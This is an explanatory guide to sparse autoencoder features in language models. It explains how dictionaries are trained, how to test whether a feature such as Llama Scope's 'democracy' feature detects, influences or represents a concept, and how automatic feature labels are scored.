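# Reading concepts and style in language model output with sparse autoencoder features

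## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what it means to call one "democracy"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a combination of units called features. It has many thousands of them, but only a few are active on any given word. Some features respond to things people have names for, such as apostrophes, legal terms or mentions of democracy. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, use features to study which concepts a model is handling as it reads or writes, and sometimes to change what it writes.

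A concept here is a human category, such as democracy or narrativity (the degree to which a text has the properties of a story). A feature is a part of a trained network. It has a number for every word of a text and a direction in a vector space, but no name. A person or, more often, another language model names it afterwards, and the name may be wrong.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

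A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. In each layer, the attention module moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "party" can reflect whether the sentence is about an election or a birthday. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately.

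Both parts add their output to the vector and leave what was there before in place. The running vector for each token is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum. After layer ℓ the vector is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the vector for the bare token and the other terms are the outputs of the layers so far. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token.

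The residual stream at a middle layer is therefore a good place to look for information the model has computed about a word in its context. But the 4,096 numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. No operation in the residual stream favours one coordinate over another, so a concept may lie along any direction. Individual neurons inside the MLPs are not much easier to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

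### Superposition

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can all be perpendicular to one another, so a model that gave each concept its own perpendicular direction could represent only 4,096 concepts. That is few for a system that handles many languages, programming, law and chess. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, since the same space can hold far more of those.

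Overlapping directions interfere with each other, so a vector that points along one also registers faintly on others. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that this interference is tolerable only if each concept is absent most of the time. For example, voting rights and chess openings seldom turn up in the same sentence, so their directions can overlap a little without much harm.

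The superposition hypothesis motivated sparse autoencoders, but their success does not prove it. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately, and that dictionary methods can find readable features even where there is no superposition.

### Encoder, code and reconstruction

Let x be the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W, adds an offset c and applies a rule σ that sets most of the results to zero:

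z = σ(Wx + c)

The result z is the sparse code. It has one entry per feature, and the entry z_i is the activation of feature i on that token. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the code:

x′ = b + Σ z_i d_i

Here b is a constant vector and d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that feature adds when active. Features with zero activation add nothing to the sum. Training adjusts all these numbers over a large body of text until x′ is close to x, and nobody specifies the concepts in advance. The full set of learned features is called the dictionary.

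*The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of partisanship in a language model, uses a sparse autoencoder that expands a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions into 32,768 features. Only 64 of these features, about one in 500, can be active at a time.

Each feature has a row in the encoder and a direction in the decoder, and the two can differ. Researchers usually treat the decoder direction as the feature's direction because, according to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), the encoder's weights may pick up whatever helps it distinguish one feature from another, while the decoder only has to compose the vector.

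Without further pressure the network would use thousands of features for every token. Three methods of forcing sparsity are common.

- **L1 penalty.** Training minimises ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ|z_i|, so every unit of activation has a cost, and λ sets how high it is. The drawback is shrinkage: the network learns activations that are too low even where a feature is plainly present. Designers also fix the length of each d_i, because otherwise the network could make z_i smaller and d_i longer and escape the penalty.
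- **TopK.** The encoder keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. There is no penalty to tune and no shrinkage. Barez and colleagues report values of k between 32 and 150 as common.
- **JumpReLU.** Each feature learns its own threshold. A value above the threshold passes through at full size, and anything below it becomes zero. By the survey's account this method reconstructs best at equal sparsity and takes the most tuning, but better reconstruction has not reliably meant better results in later use.

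The choice affects what a zero activation means. In a TopK dictionary, a democracy feature can be zero on a token in a sentence about elections only because k other features scored higher on that token.

The rebuilt vector also never exactly matches the original. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), another partisanship study, measured how much this loss matters for one concept, the party behind a tweet. It compared two probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to read a concept from a model's internal activity. One probe used the raw residual stream and the other used the sparse code with 64 active features. At layer 18, the sparse code captured most but not all of the partisan signal, and reading the features cannot recover what the dictionary leaves out.

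### Where the method and the dictionaries come from

Neuroscientists were already applying sparse coding to natural images in the 1990s. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They found the resulting features easier to describe than neurons or the directions found by standard statistical methods, although this advantage almost vanished in the final layer. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the approach up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and published the results in its Transformer Circuits Thread.

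Few researchers now need to train a dictionary from scratch. Google DeepMind released a large open set for its Gemma 2 models (*Gemma Scope*, 2024) and another for Gemma 3 (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Both use JumpReLU. Llama Scope covers every layer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained as a chat assistant, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features per dictionary. A dictionary's features depend on the text used to train it. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 Gemma Scope features and found that a large share of them concerned programming.

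### One entry on Neuronpedia

Readers can browse most of these dictionaries on Neuronpedia, which its *Introduction* describes as a public database of data from inside models, with free tools for testing ideas about those models. Every feature has its own page. Llama Scope's dictionary for layer 22 has 32,768 features, and Neuronpedia labels feature 26658 "terms and phrases related to democracy and political ideology".

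GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the feature's label. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that a language model usually proposes a description based on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. The label is therefore a guess based only on the strongest activations in a sample of texts.

The page gives the feature an activation density of 0.013%, meaning it fires on about one token in 7,700. These statistics come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total, so the feature would be active on roughly 400 tokens. This is a narrow feature. A much broader one, labeled "references to societal issues and governance", fires on 2.322% of tokens, or about one in 43, according to Neuronpedia.

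A feature's **promoted tokens** are those whose scores rise most if one multiplies its decoder direction directly into the model's output scores, skipping the layers in between. For feature 26658, the top token is "atically", at 0.19, followed by tokens such as "áticas", "-leaning", " Party", " process" and " deficit". These make sense as continuations. "Atically" completes "democratically", and "áticas" completes the same root in Spanish or Portuguese. "Process" and "deficit" follow "democratic" in writing about government, while "Party" and "-leaning" follow "Democratic" in writing about American elections. The feature seems tied to both senses of the word, but its label clearly covers only one. The list also includes "endoza", the end of the surname Mendoza, which has no obvious connection to democracy and may be noise, since all these scores are low.

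A feature from Gemma 2 2B is labelled "terms related to democracy and its various forms and criticisms" on Neuronpedia, which is nearly the same as the Llama feature's label. But all ten of its promoted tokens are forms of the word "democracy", from "democracy" itself at 1.94 down to the fragment "democrá". One would expect this feature to push a model towards writing the word "democracy", and the Llama feature to push it towards finishing a phrase that starts with "democratic", a difference the labels don't show.

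**Top activating texts.** A feature page can also list passages in order of activation and show the token on which the feature fired. The strongest activations usually make the label look convincing, but the weaker ones are more informative. Neuronpedia labels one feature of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, "mentions of different ideologies and their related concepts", but the feature responds partly to spelling. Its highest activations, between 31 and 32, are on "ideology" and "ideological" in political prose. It also fires at 25.35 on the "Ide" of *Ideomancer*, in what looks like a citation of a magazine, which is as strong as its activation on some real mentions of ideology. At around 11, it fires on "Ideas" and "Ideally" in passages about food photography and volunteers at a sports event.

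### Detection, influence, identity

Calling feature 26658 "the democracy feature" could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

The most modest is **detection**: the feature fires when the concept is in the text. The right evidence comes from a contrast set, a collection of texts with and without the concept that otherwise match as closely as possible. Researchers count how often the feature fires in each group. A common summary is the AUC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher on the feature than a random text without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lists of top activating texts cannot replace this test, because they leave out every text about democracy on which the feature did not fire. Features can miss cases even for something as simple as punctuation. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fired almost only on apostrophes, but not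 on all of them, because other features covered those in "I'll" and "don't". Democracy is harder to detect because a text can describe it without using any of its vocabulary. A feature tied to the word would miss "The president lost, and went home."

A feature that activates on text about democracy may represent a related concept instead. *The Amplifying Mirror* describes a feature that activates on voting rights and democracy framing. It drew attention because it helped predict that a tweet was by a Democrat. On that evidence, it could represent democracy, one party's way of talking about democracy, or the voting-rights disputes of a particular period.

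A stronger claim is **influence**, which means that changing the feature changes the output, and only an intervention can support it. Ablation removes the feature's contribution from the residual stream while the model runs. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the stream while the model writes. Barez and colleagues list three things to check: ablation should remove the concept from the output (necessity), activating the feature alone should bring it in (sufficiency), and the effect should match the concept and little else (specificity). A random control repeats the intervention with randomly picked features or directions to show how much of the change any disturbance of that size would have caused.

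A feature that detects a concept does not necessarily influence the model's output. The subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a label that names "an activation regime rather than a causal axis", meaning the conditions under which a feature fires and not what it does. A feature can also detect one token and promote another. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated their apostrophe feature, the score of the letter "s", which usually comes next, fell most. The promoted tokens of feature 26658 suggest the same pattern, but that list is predicted from the feature's direction without running the model, so it is not a test of what the feature does.

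**Identity**, the strongest claim, is that the feature is the model's own representation of democracy. The public dictionaries give reasons to doubt this claim, which the phrase "the democracy feature" implies, because they contain several democracy features. Llama Scope has another at layer 14 and one more at layer 25. According to Neuronpedia, the layer 14 feature promotes tokens such as "anism" and "strains" that mean little to a reader, and the layer 25 feature shares five of its ten promoted tokens with feature 26658. In Gemma 2 9B, a single dictionary at layer 2 contains two democracy features. One, which Neuronpedia labels "references to democracy and democratic concepts", promotes "democracy" along with "ceremony" and "sacred" and fires on 0.346% of tokens. The other promotes forms of "democratic" and, according to Neuronpedia, fires on 0.156%.

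Barez and colleagues report that two training runs on the same data, with different random starting values, often have fewer than half their features in common, though frequent and clear features tend to appear in both. A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct the model's activity well without finding the directions the model uses. Even if the activity comes from some true set of directions, several combinations can add up to the same vector when those directions overlap heavily, and the autoencoder may find one that the model does not use. The survey recommends treating a dictionary as one valid approximation among several. For example, researchers found a single direction that turns a model's refusals on and off, but the survey warns that this does not make it the only way the model represents refusal.

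Showing that a feature is the model's concept of democracy would require more than showing that it detects the concept and influences the model's output. The feature should reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary or change its size. Its direction should agree with one found by other means, such as a probe for democracy. Interventions should show that the model depends on the feature across the whole range of the concept, in texts about ancient Athens as well as Congress, and that no other feature can serve the same function. Neuronpedia pages were not designed to provide this evidence, and they contain none of it.

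Even a feature that passed would show less than its name suggests. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes the concepts that are active in a system from what the system represents about them. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the content could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a perfect democracy feature could fire equally on a defence of democracy and an attack on it. It would show that the subject is democracy, but not whether the model is asserting, quoting or denying something.

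## Defining the concept and finding features that follow it

Before searching a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for features that follow a concept such as democracy, researchers have to turn the concept into labelled text. They usually build a contrast set, or score each text if the concept comes in degrees. The search then picks the features whose activations best match the labels, so any error in the labels also affects which features it picks.

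Defining a concept means deciding which borderline texts count as examples of it. An article about the Democratic Party's fundraising might or might not be about democracy, and so might a complaint about a rigged election, or a story in which villagers vote on where to dig a well and nobody uses a political word. Two researchers who decide these cases differently will build different contrast sets and may well give the name "democracy feature" to different features.

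Splitting the concept into parts makes such decisions easier to see. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) define narrativity as the mean of three ratings from 1 to 5. The ratings cover agency (how prominent the characters experiencing the events are), event sequencing (how clearly the events follow one another) and world building (how vividly a reader can imagine the setting). Separate ratings let them compare a feature with each part as well as with the overall score. However, texts with different ratings can get the same overall score, as when one is rated 1, 3 and 5 and another is rated 3 on every part.

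Ready-made labels save this work but often record something other than the concept. *The Neutral Mask*, for instance, takes its party labels from congressional tweets, and each label gives the author's party even if the tweet congratulates a school team.

Some labels are wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, but many of the sentences that activated it were labelled grammatical. When the researchers read those sentences, they found that many were ungrammatical. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the models may have been too strict. Even 13% is enough to change which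 of two similar features scores higher.

### The two halves of a contrast set

Suppose the positive examples of democracy are newspaper editorials about elections, and the negative examples are recipes and short product reviews. Many features would separate the two groups. "Vote" and "government" appear almost only in the editorials, so a feature for either word would separate them as well as a feature for democracy. The editorials are also more formal and argumentative, so features for register would separate them too, as would features for the datelines and typography of the few newspapers the editorials come from.

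A feature is more likely to fire at least once in a longer text, so a researcher who counts the texts in which it fires can mistake a difference in length for a difference in how much the texts discuss democracy. If the broad "societal issues and governance" feature, with its density of 2.322%, fired independently on each token, it would fire at least once in about 37% of 20-token reviews and 90% of 100-token editorials, whatever they were about.

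Kantamneni and colleagues found features that scored fairly well while tracking something other than the intended concept. In a set of human and AI-written texts, a single feature reached an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In another set, where the task was to pick out headlines from the Obama years, a feature for strings of numbers scored 0.782.

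A minimal pair removes most of these differences by changing only the part of a sentence that carries the concept. In *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied 18 linguistic phenomena, from plural nouns to politeness, and built minimal pairs wherever the changed sentence still made sense. For plurals, they changed only "books" to "book", which often broke the grammar. They therefore added counterfactual sentences, which are grammatical but lack the phenomenon. For the genitive, as in "the roof of the house", one counterfactual was "She is afraid of spiders". It uses "of" differently, so a feature that merely follows the word would activate there too and fail the test.

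A democracy set can separate the word from the concept in the same way:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Political word present** | Democracy survived because the losers accepted the count. | The Democratic Republic of the Congo exports cobalt. |
| **Political word absent** | The president lost the vote and left office. | The president lost the war and left office. |

A feature that follows the vocabulary fires on the examples in the top row, and one that follows the concept fires on those in the left column. The examples in the bottom row differ by only one word, so length, register and source cannot explain a difference in activation between them. The word "vote" is still a clue to the concept, though, so a good set would include pairs without it.

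The sentences in minimal pairs are artificial. Jing and colleagues wrote 5 to 10 examples of each type by hand and had a language model generate most of the rest, so the whole set may share patterns typical of that model's writing. Minimal pairs also work badly for narrativity or register, which don't depend on any single word. To study these, researchers have to match whole texts on topic, length and source, or adjust for these properties statistically. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) includes such properties in the statistical model that selects the features, but this can only correct for properties that researchers have recorded.

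The choice of negative examples also affects what a match means. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, looked for topic features by comparing sports articles with business articles. Such a comparison finds features for sport or for business, and perhaps none for topic in general. Likewise, comparing texts about democracy with recipes mostly finds features for politics. Texts about monarchies and military governments make a harder and more useful comparison.

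### Dictionary, layer and token position

Most public dictionaries were trained on general text, so they may lack the distinctions needed to study tweets or novels. *The Neutral Mask* avoids this by using a dictionary trained on the 190,491 congressional tweets it analyses. But that is fewer than six tweets for each of the 32,768 features, so some features may reflect quirks of this collection. Carlson's statistical framework for economists, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), requires the measuring instrument to be independent of the data under test. A dictionary trained on other text meets that condition and also works for studies with only a few hundred texts.

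Using a dictionary trained on another version of the model carries a similar risk, as when researchers apply Llama Scope's base-model dictionaries to a chat version. Further training can shift the residual stream, and an encoder fitted to the old vectors may encode the new ones poorly. Zhou and colleagues faced a comparable shift in diffusion language models, which write by gradually filling in masked text. The models' activity changed with the share of text still masked, so the researchers trained their dictionaries across the full range of masking levels. Before searching for features, anyone who borrows a dictionary can at least compare its reconstruction error on the new model and texts with its error on the old ones. A large increase means the activations are unreliable.

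The right layer depends on the concept. Jing and colleagues found representative features in Llama 3.1 8B for the past tense at layer 8, for simile at layer 26 and for politeness at layer 31, the last layer, counting from zero. The features that were inactive in early layers mostly concerned meaning, and those inactive in late layers mostly concerned syntax. According to *The Amplifying Mirror*, partisanship is spread over many directions early in the network and concentrated in a smaller set of features later. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because ordinary probes worked best there. Searching every layer avoids having to choose one but multiplies the number of tests.

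A feature also has one activation per token, while the label usually belongs to the whole text. There are several ways to reduce the many numbers to one:

- **Last token.** Kantamneni and colleagues use this value because the model has read everything by then. It is sensitive to how texts end, as the full stops showed.
- **Maximum.** This suits a concept that appears in one phrase, but it favours long texts. Carlson goes further and records only whether the feature fired at all, on the grounds that nobody yet understands well what the size of an activation means.
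- **Mean.** Liu and colleagues average over all tokens, which suits a quality that runs through a text. A single strong activation in a long passage nearly disappears.

Texts that a program has padded to equal length need one more precaution, because the filler tokens can activate features too.

### Search methods

The quickest way to search is to type "democracy" into Neuronpedia and read the labels. This takes seconds and needs no contrast set, but it misses every feature with a bad label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian items with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Carlson adds that ready-made labels usually fit poorly on text that differs from the dictionary's training data. The features found by a label search are therefore candidates that still need one of the tests below.

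With a contrast set, the simplest test compares mean activations. Let m₁ and m₀ be a feature's means in the halves with and without the concept, and v₁ and v₀ the variances. Ranking features by |m₁ − m₀| favours those with large activations in general. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing by the typical spread:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / √((v₁ + v₀)/2)

Cohen's d is biased against narrow features. A feature that fires at strength 2 on 10% of the democracy texts and never on the others has a d of 0.47. A feature that fires at strength 1 on half the democracy texts has a d of 0.97, about twice as high, even if it also fires at that strength on 10% of the other texts. Zhou and colleagues kept the 50 features with the largest d in each direction at each layer, provided that they also passed a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and so is less sensitive to a few extreme values.

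**Rank correlation** replaces the mean difference when the concept has a graded score. Spearman's ρ ranks the texts once by activation and once by score, then correlates the two rankings:

ρ = cov(R_a, R_s) / (sd(R_a) · sd(R_s))

Here R_a and R_s are the ranks. A high ρ requires only that one quantity rise consistently with the other, even if the relationship isn't linear. Liu and colleagues computed ρ between each feature's token-average activation and narrativity over 13,530 texts with machine-generated ratings, and kept features with ρ of at least 0.5. That left 695 features in GPT-2 small, 2,529 in Gemma 2 2B and 1,211 in Llama 3.1 8B.

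The cutoff excludes rare features almost automatically. All the texts on which a feature is inactive tie for last place, and if their share is s, ρ cannot exceed about √(1 − s³). A feature inactive on 98% of texts can reach only 0.24, even if it fires on the right 2% and ranks them correctly. To pass 0.5, it must be active on at least roughly one text in eleven. The cutoff suits narrativity, which many texts have to some degree, but a search for democracy in general prose would miss a feature as narrow as Llama Scope's 26658.

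A **sparse logistic probe** considers the features jointly. It predicts the label from a weighted sum of activations z_i:

P(concept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + Σ w_i z_i)))

Training adds an L1 penalty, this time on the weights w_i, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Kantamneni and colleagues first narrow the dictionary to the 16 or 128 features with the largest mean difference, since a probe with thousands of inputs and few examples can fit almost any set of labels. *The Neutral Mask* fits a logistic probe to its whole dictionary and ranks the features by the size of their weights.

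A large weight can overstate a feature's importance. If two features fire on the same texts, the penalty may keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily, and a feature with small activations needs a large weight to have any effect. *The Neutral Mask* also computes the dot product between each feature's decoder direction and the direction of a party probe on the residual stream. This measure needs no further texts, but it doesn't account for how often the feature is active.

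**Minimal-contrast scoring** is the method of Jing and colleagues. If p₁ is the share of sentences with the phenomenon on which a feature fires, and p₀ the share of control sentences, they compute

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

FRC = 2 · PN · PS / (PN + PS)

PN, the probability of necessity, falls when the feature also fires on the controls. PS, the probability of sufficiency, falls when the feature misses real cases. FRC is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high. A feature that fires on 60% of real cases and on no controls has a PN of 1, a PS of 0.6 and an FRC of 0.75. PN and PS concern the input text, unlike the necessity and sufficiency of an intervention, which concern the model's output.

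To find candidates, Jing and colleagues remove background features that fire on almost any text, then rank the rest by the share of sentences that activate them. At layer 26, this ranked the target feature for politeness 6th and the one for simile 13th, whereas ranking by total activation put them 115th and 1,135th. The sentence sets are small, with about 160 sentences per phenomenon, and the experiments together took less than an hour of GPU time.

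Most of their features have an FRC above 0.9, and several reach 1. Metaphor scores lowest, at 0.816, because its feature misses almost a third of the cases. Two choices make these scores higher than they might be on new text. The researchers selected features on the same sentences they used for scoring, and they ignored activations below a fifth of the maximum when calculating PN. Their simile feature fires at 3.288 on "like" in "sparkled like stars" and at 0.557 on "like" in "He looks like his father". The cutoff removes the second activation, although a contrast set should reveal such weak responses to the word alone.

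An **unsupervised comparison** starts with two bodies of text and no predefined concept. It compares how often each feature fires in the two texts and leaves interpretation for later. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this method to the outputs of different language models. One of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 asks users for additional context more often than GPT-5 does. Others concern malformed characters and punctuation at the ends of lines, which may be real differences but are probably not what a reader is looking for.

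Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, measure what share of the texts that activate a feature has a given label, or what share a classifier gets wrong. Ranking features by this share helps because even their small dictionary of 6,144 features is too big to browse. The ranking can mislead, though, because a feature that activates on only one text, a sports article, scores 100% for sport. Five doctoral students who tried the tool wanted to see whole texts, because short snippets hid the context and made it hard to tell a classifier's error from a wrong label.

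### Chance hits and held-out texts

Suppose none of the 131,072 features in a large dictionary is related to democracy. If a researcher tests each one and accepts those with p below 0.001, about 131 will pass by chance. With a dictionary of that size at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, nearly 4,200 will pass.

These 131 false hits will look impressive, because with 100 texts in each half, a feature needs a Cohen's d of roughly 0.47 to pass. Some will also have top activating texts that suggest a plausible interpretation.

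Carlson works through a case with a looser threshold, in which 100 of 10,000 features truly differ between two groups. At the usual 5% level, a researcher who finds all 100 will also accept 495 others, so about 83% of the discoveries are false. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 131,072 features and an overall level of 5%, the threshold falls to about 0.0000004, which weak but real differences will fail to meet. Carlson's framework instead limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. It finds more features than the Bonferroni correction while still accounting for the complicated ways in which features fire together. The analysis takes about an hour on a single A100, a data-centre GPU.

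A held-out set gives a simpler check. If 50 features really follow democracy and all of them pass the first test along with the 131 chance hits, there are 181 candidates, 72% of them false. The researcher then tests only these candidates on new texts, requiring p below 0.05 and an effect in the same direction as before. About three of the false ones pass. If the new set is large enough to detect 90% of the real ones, 45 of those pass too, and the false share drops to around 7%. The effect sizes of the chance hits fall back towards zero on the new texts, and those of the real features usually shrink a little, because the first test selected features whose measured effects happened to be large.

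Validating features on held-out texts works only if those texts are independent of the selection texts and played no part in choosing the layer, the pooling or the cutoff. If each set contains half of the same speech, a feature that tracks the speaker can pass both selection and validation. Liu and colleagues selected features with machine-made ratings and validated them on 394 held-out texts with human ratings, so the two steps used different kinds of ratings as well as different texts. The validation ablated the features in sets, so it supports the selection as a whole more than any single feature.

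New texts from the same collection share its confounds. The full-stop feature would pass any held-out test where AI texts still ended in full stops. Texts from another source are a harder test. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in their French translations. It did not fire on the French phrase at all, so it followed the English words rather than the kind of room.

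### How features compare with plain probes

When the concept is known in advance, a probe on the raw residual stream can detect it without a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy or whether a headline made the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features, and reproduced the main results on Llama 3.1 8B.

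The experiment imitates a researcher with several tools. For each task, the researcher tries five ordinary methods on the model's raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data. The chosen method is then scored on a separate test set. The experiment tests whether adding probes on SAE features to the list of methods improves that score. Choosing on validation data avoids the mistake of trying many dictionaries and reporting whichever scores best on the test set.

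With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAE probes to do better in harder conditions, where a short list of meaningful features might prevent overfitting. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as uneven as 5% to 95%, and label noise that flipped up to half the labels, but SAE probes had no meaningful advantage on average in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. Removing features that looked irrelevant recovered only 0.024 of AUC on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the AUC lost.

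The last token might give SAE probes too little information, so the researchers also tried taking each feature's maximum over all tokens. This raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use all tokens. Newer kinds of sparse autoencoder did slightly better than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

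In one more encouraging result, the single grammar feature beat both a 128-feature probe and logistic regression on the mislabelled CoLA sentences, after all three had learned from the faulty labels. But logistic regression could also have revealed both the faulty labels and the full stops.

### Discovering concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept these results but dispute what they imply. They also cite a test by Wu and colleagues (2025) with 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods detected concepts better than SAE features did. They argue that this is unsurprising because an SAE's reconstruction leaves out some information. But in all these tests the researcher supplies the concept. Peng and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are most useful when the researcher is looking for the concept, for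 example when asking which properties of a headline attract readers. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, and still count as unknown because nobody could have named it beforehand.

Their main evidence comes from a method for generating hypotheses. It trains a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of whole texts, selects the features that predict an outcome and has a language model describe them. On data such as news headlines and congressional speeches, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or direct prompting, and human raters found them more helpful. Carlson prefers not to select features by prediction, because doing so narrows the search and gives the researcher one more thing to adjust.

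Other examples come from inside language models. Researchers at Anthropic used a method similar to a sparse autoencoder to study a model writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported that interpretation. Another group compared two sizes of the OLMo 2 model and found that the larger was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, a difference few people would have thought to build a probe for.

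Peng and colleagues also point out that discovery can work even with unreliable features. Once a feature has suggested a concept, people or language models can label the texts for it directly, without the activations, and check whether the pattern holds. In detection, however, every text the feature misses is an error in the result. The check can expose a bad suggestion, but it cannot recover a concept for which the dictionary has no feature. The division between known and unknown concepts is also not absolute, and the paper cites newer work in which SAEs do well with known ones.

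Someone studying democracy starts with a known concept, so the natural benchmark is a plain probe on the same contrast set. A single feature that scores far below the probe is a poor detector. However, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a plain classifier finds only one coarse direction per task, whereas a dictionary can break the signal into many. A democracy probe gives each text one score, but the features behind a similar score might separate voting rights, election results and party names, each of which can then have its own contrast set.

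## Checking what a feature's label claims

A search returns feature numbers, and reading their labels is the quickest way to learn what the features represent. But a label such as "references to democracy" is based on a small sample of passages and is applied to every text on which the feature fires. Before relying on a label, a researcher should know how the model produced it and how well it predicts the feature's behaviour on other texts.

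### From passages to a label

To label a feature, a program runs the language model over a large collection of text, records the feature's activation on every token and selects passages where the feature fired. Many pipelines select only the passages with the strongest activations. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts the passages into four bands by activation strength and takes five from each, so the sample includes as many weak activations as strong ones.

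A second language model then reads the passages, with the firing tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group with open-source tools for this task, also shows the model the size of each activation and the tokens that the feature promotes. The promoted tokens help when the passages fit several labels. A feature that fires on passages about elections could be labelled "politics", "democracy" or "voting", but if it promotes "ballot", it is most likely about voting.

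Different models can give the same feature contradictory labels. Kim and colleagues collected labels from three models and treated agreement as a sign of reliability, although models can also agree because they share a bias. Labels can also be wrong in less obvious ways. Some features that track narrativity have automatic labels about punctuation, and researchers have described one political feature in two different ways.

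### Simulation, detection and generation

Nobody has a list of correct labels to compare with, so researchers score a label by how well it predicts the feature's activations.

In **simulation**, a language model receives the label and a text and predicts the feature's activation on each token. The score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activations. This method is detailed but slow. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) criticizes the approach as entirely correlational. A label can score well by naming something that usually accompanies the real trigger, such as "elections" for a feature that fires on the word "ballot".

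In **detection**, a scoring model receives the label and a mixture of passages, some in which the feature fired and some chosen at random from those in which it didn't, and judges whether the feature fired in each. A variant called fuzzing tests individual tokens. The model receives passages with either the firing tokens or random other tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. A high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the label describes the topic of the passages correctly but not the specific tokens on which the feature fires. Kim and colleagues took both tests from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced five scoring methods that need less compute than earlier ones.

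In **generation**, a model writes new texts from the label alone that should activate the feature. The score is the share of those texts that do.

Detection and generation tests miss different errors. Suppose a feature fires only on texts about voting but is labeled "politics". The label would still do well in a detection test, because the scoring model only has to separate texts about voting from random passages, few of which are political. A generation test would reveal the error, because generated sentences about taxes or diplomacy would not activate the feature. Now suppose the feature fires on both voting and auctions but is labeled "voting". The label would get a perfect score in a generation test, because every generated sentence about voting activates the feature. It would score lower in a detection test, because the auction passages activate the feature but don't match the label.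 Generated texts can also be too alike. Given the label "stop", a model might write ten sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop".

When texts generated to match a feature's label fail to activate the feature, either the label is wrong or the feature fires inconsistently on its subject. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) distinguishes these cases by testing how often a feature fires on new texts similar to the passages that activate it most strongly. A feature that fails to fire on many of these texts is inconsistent, whether or not its label is correct.

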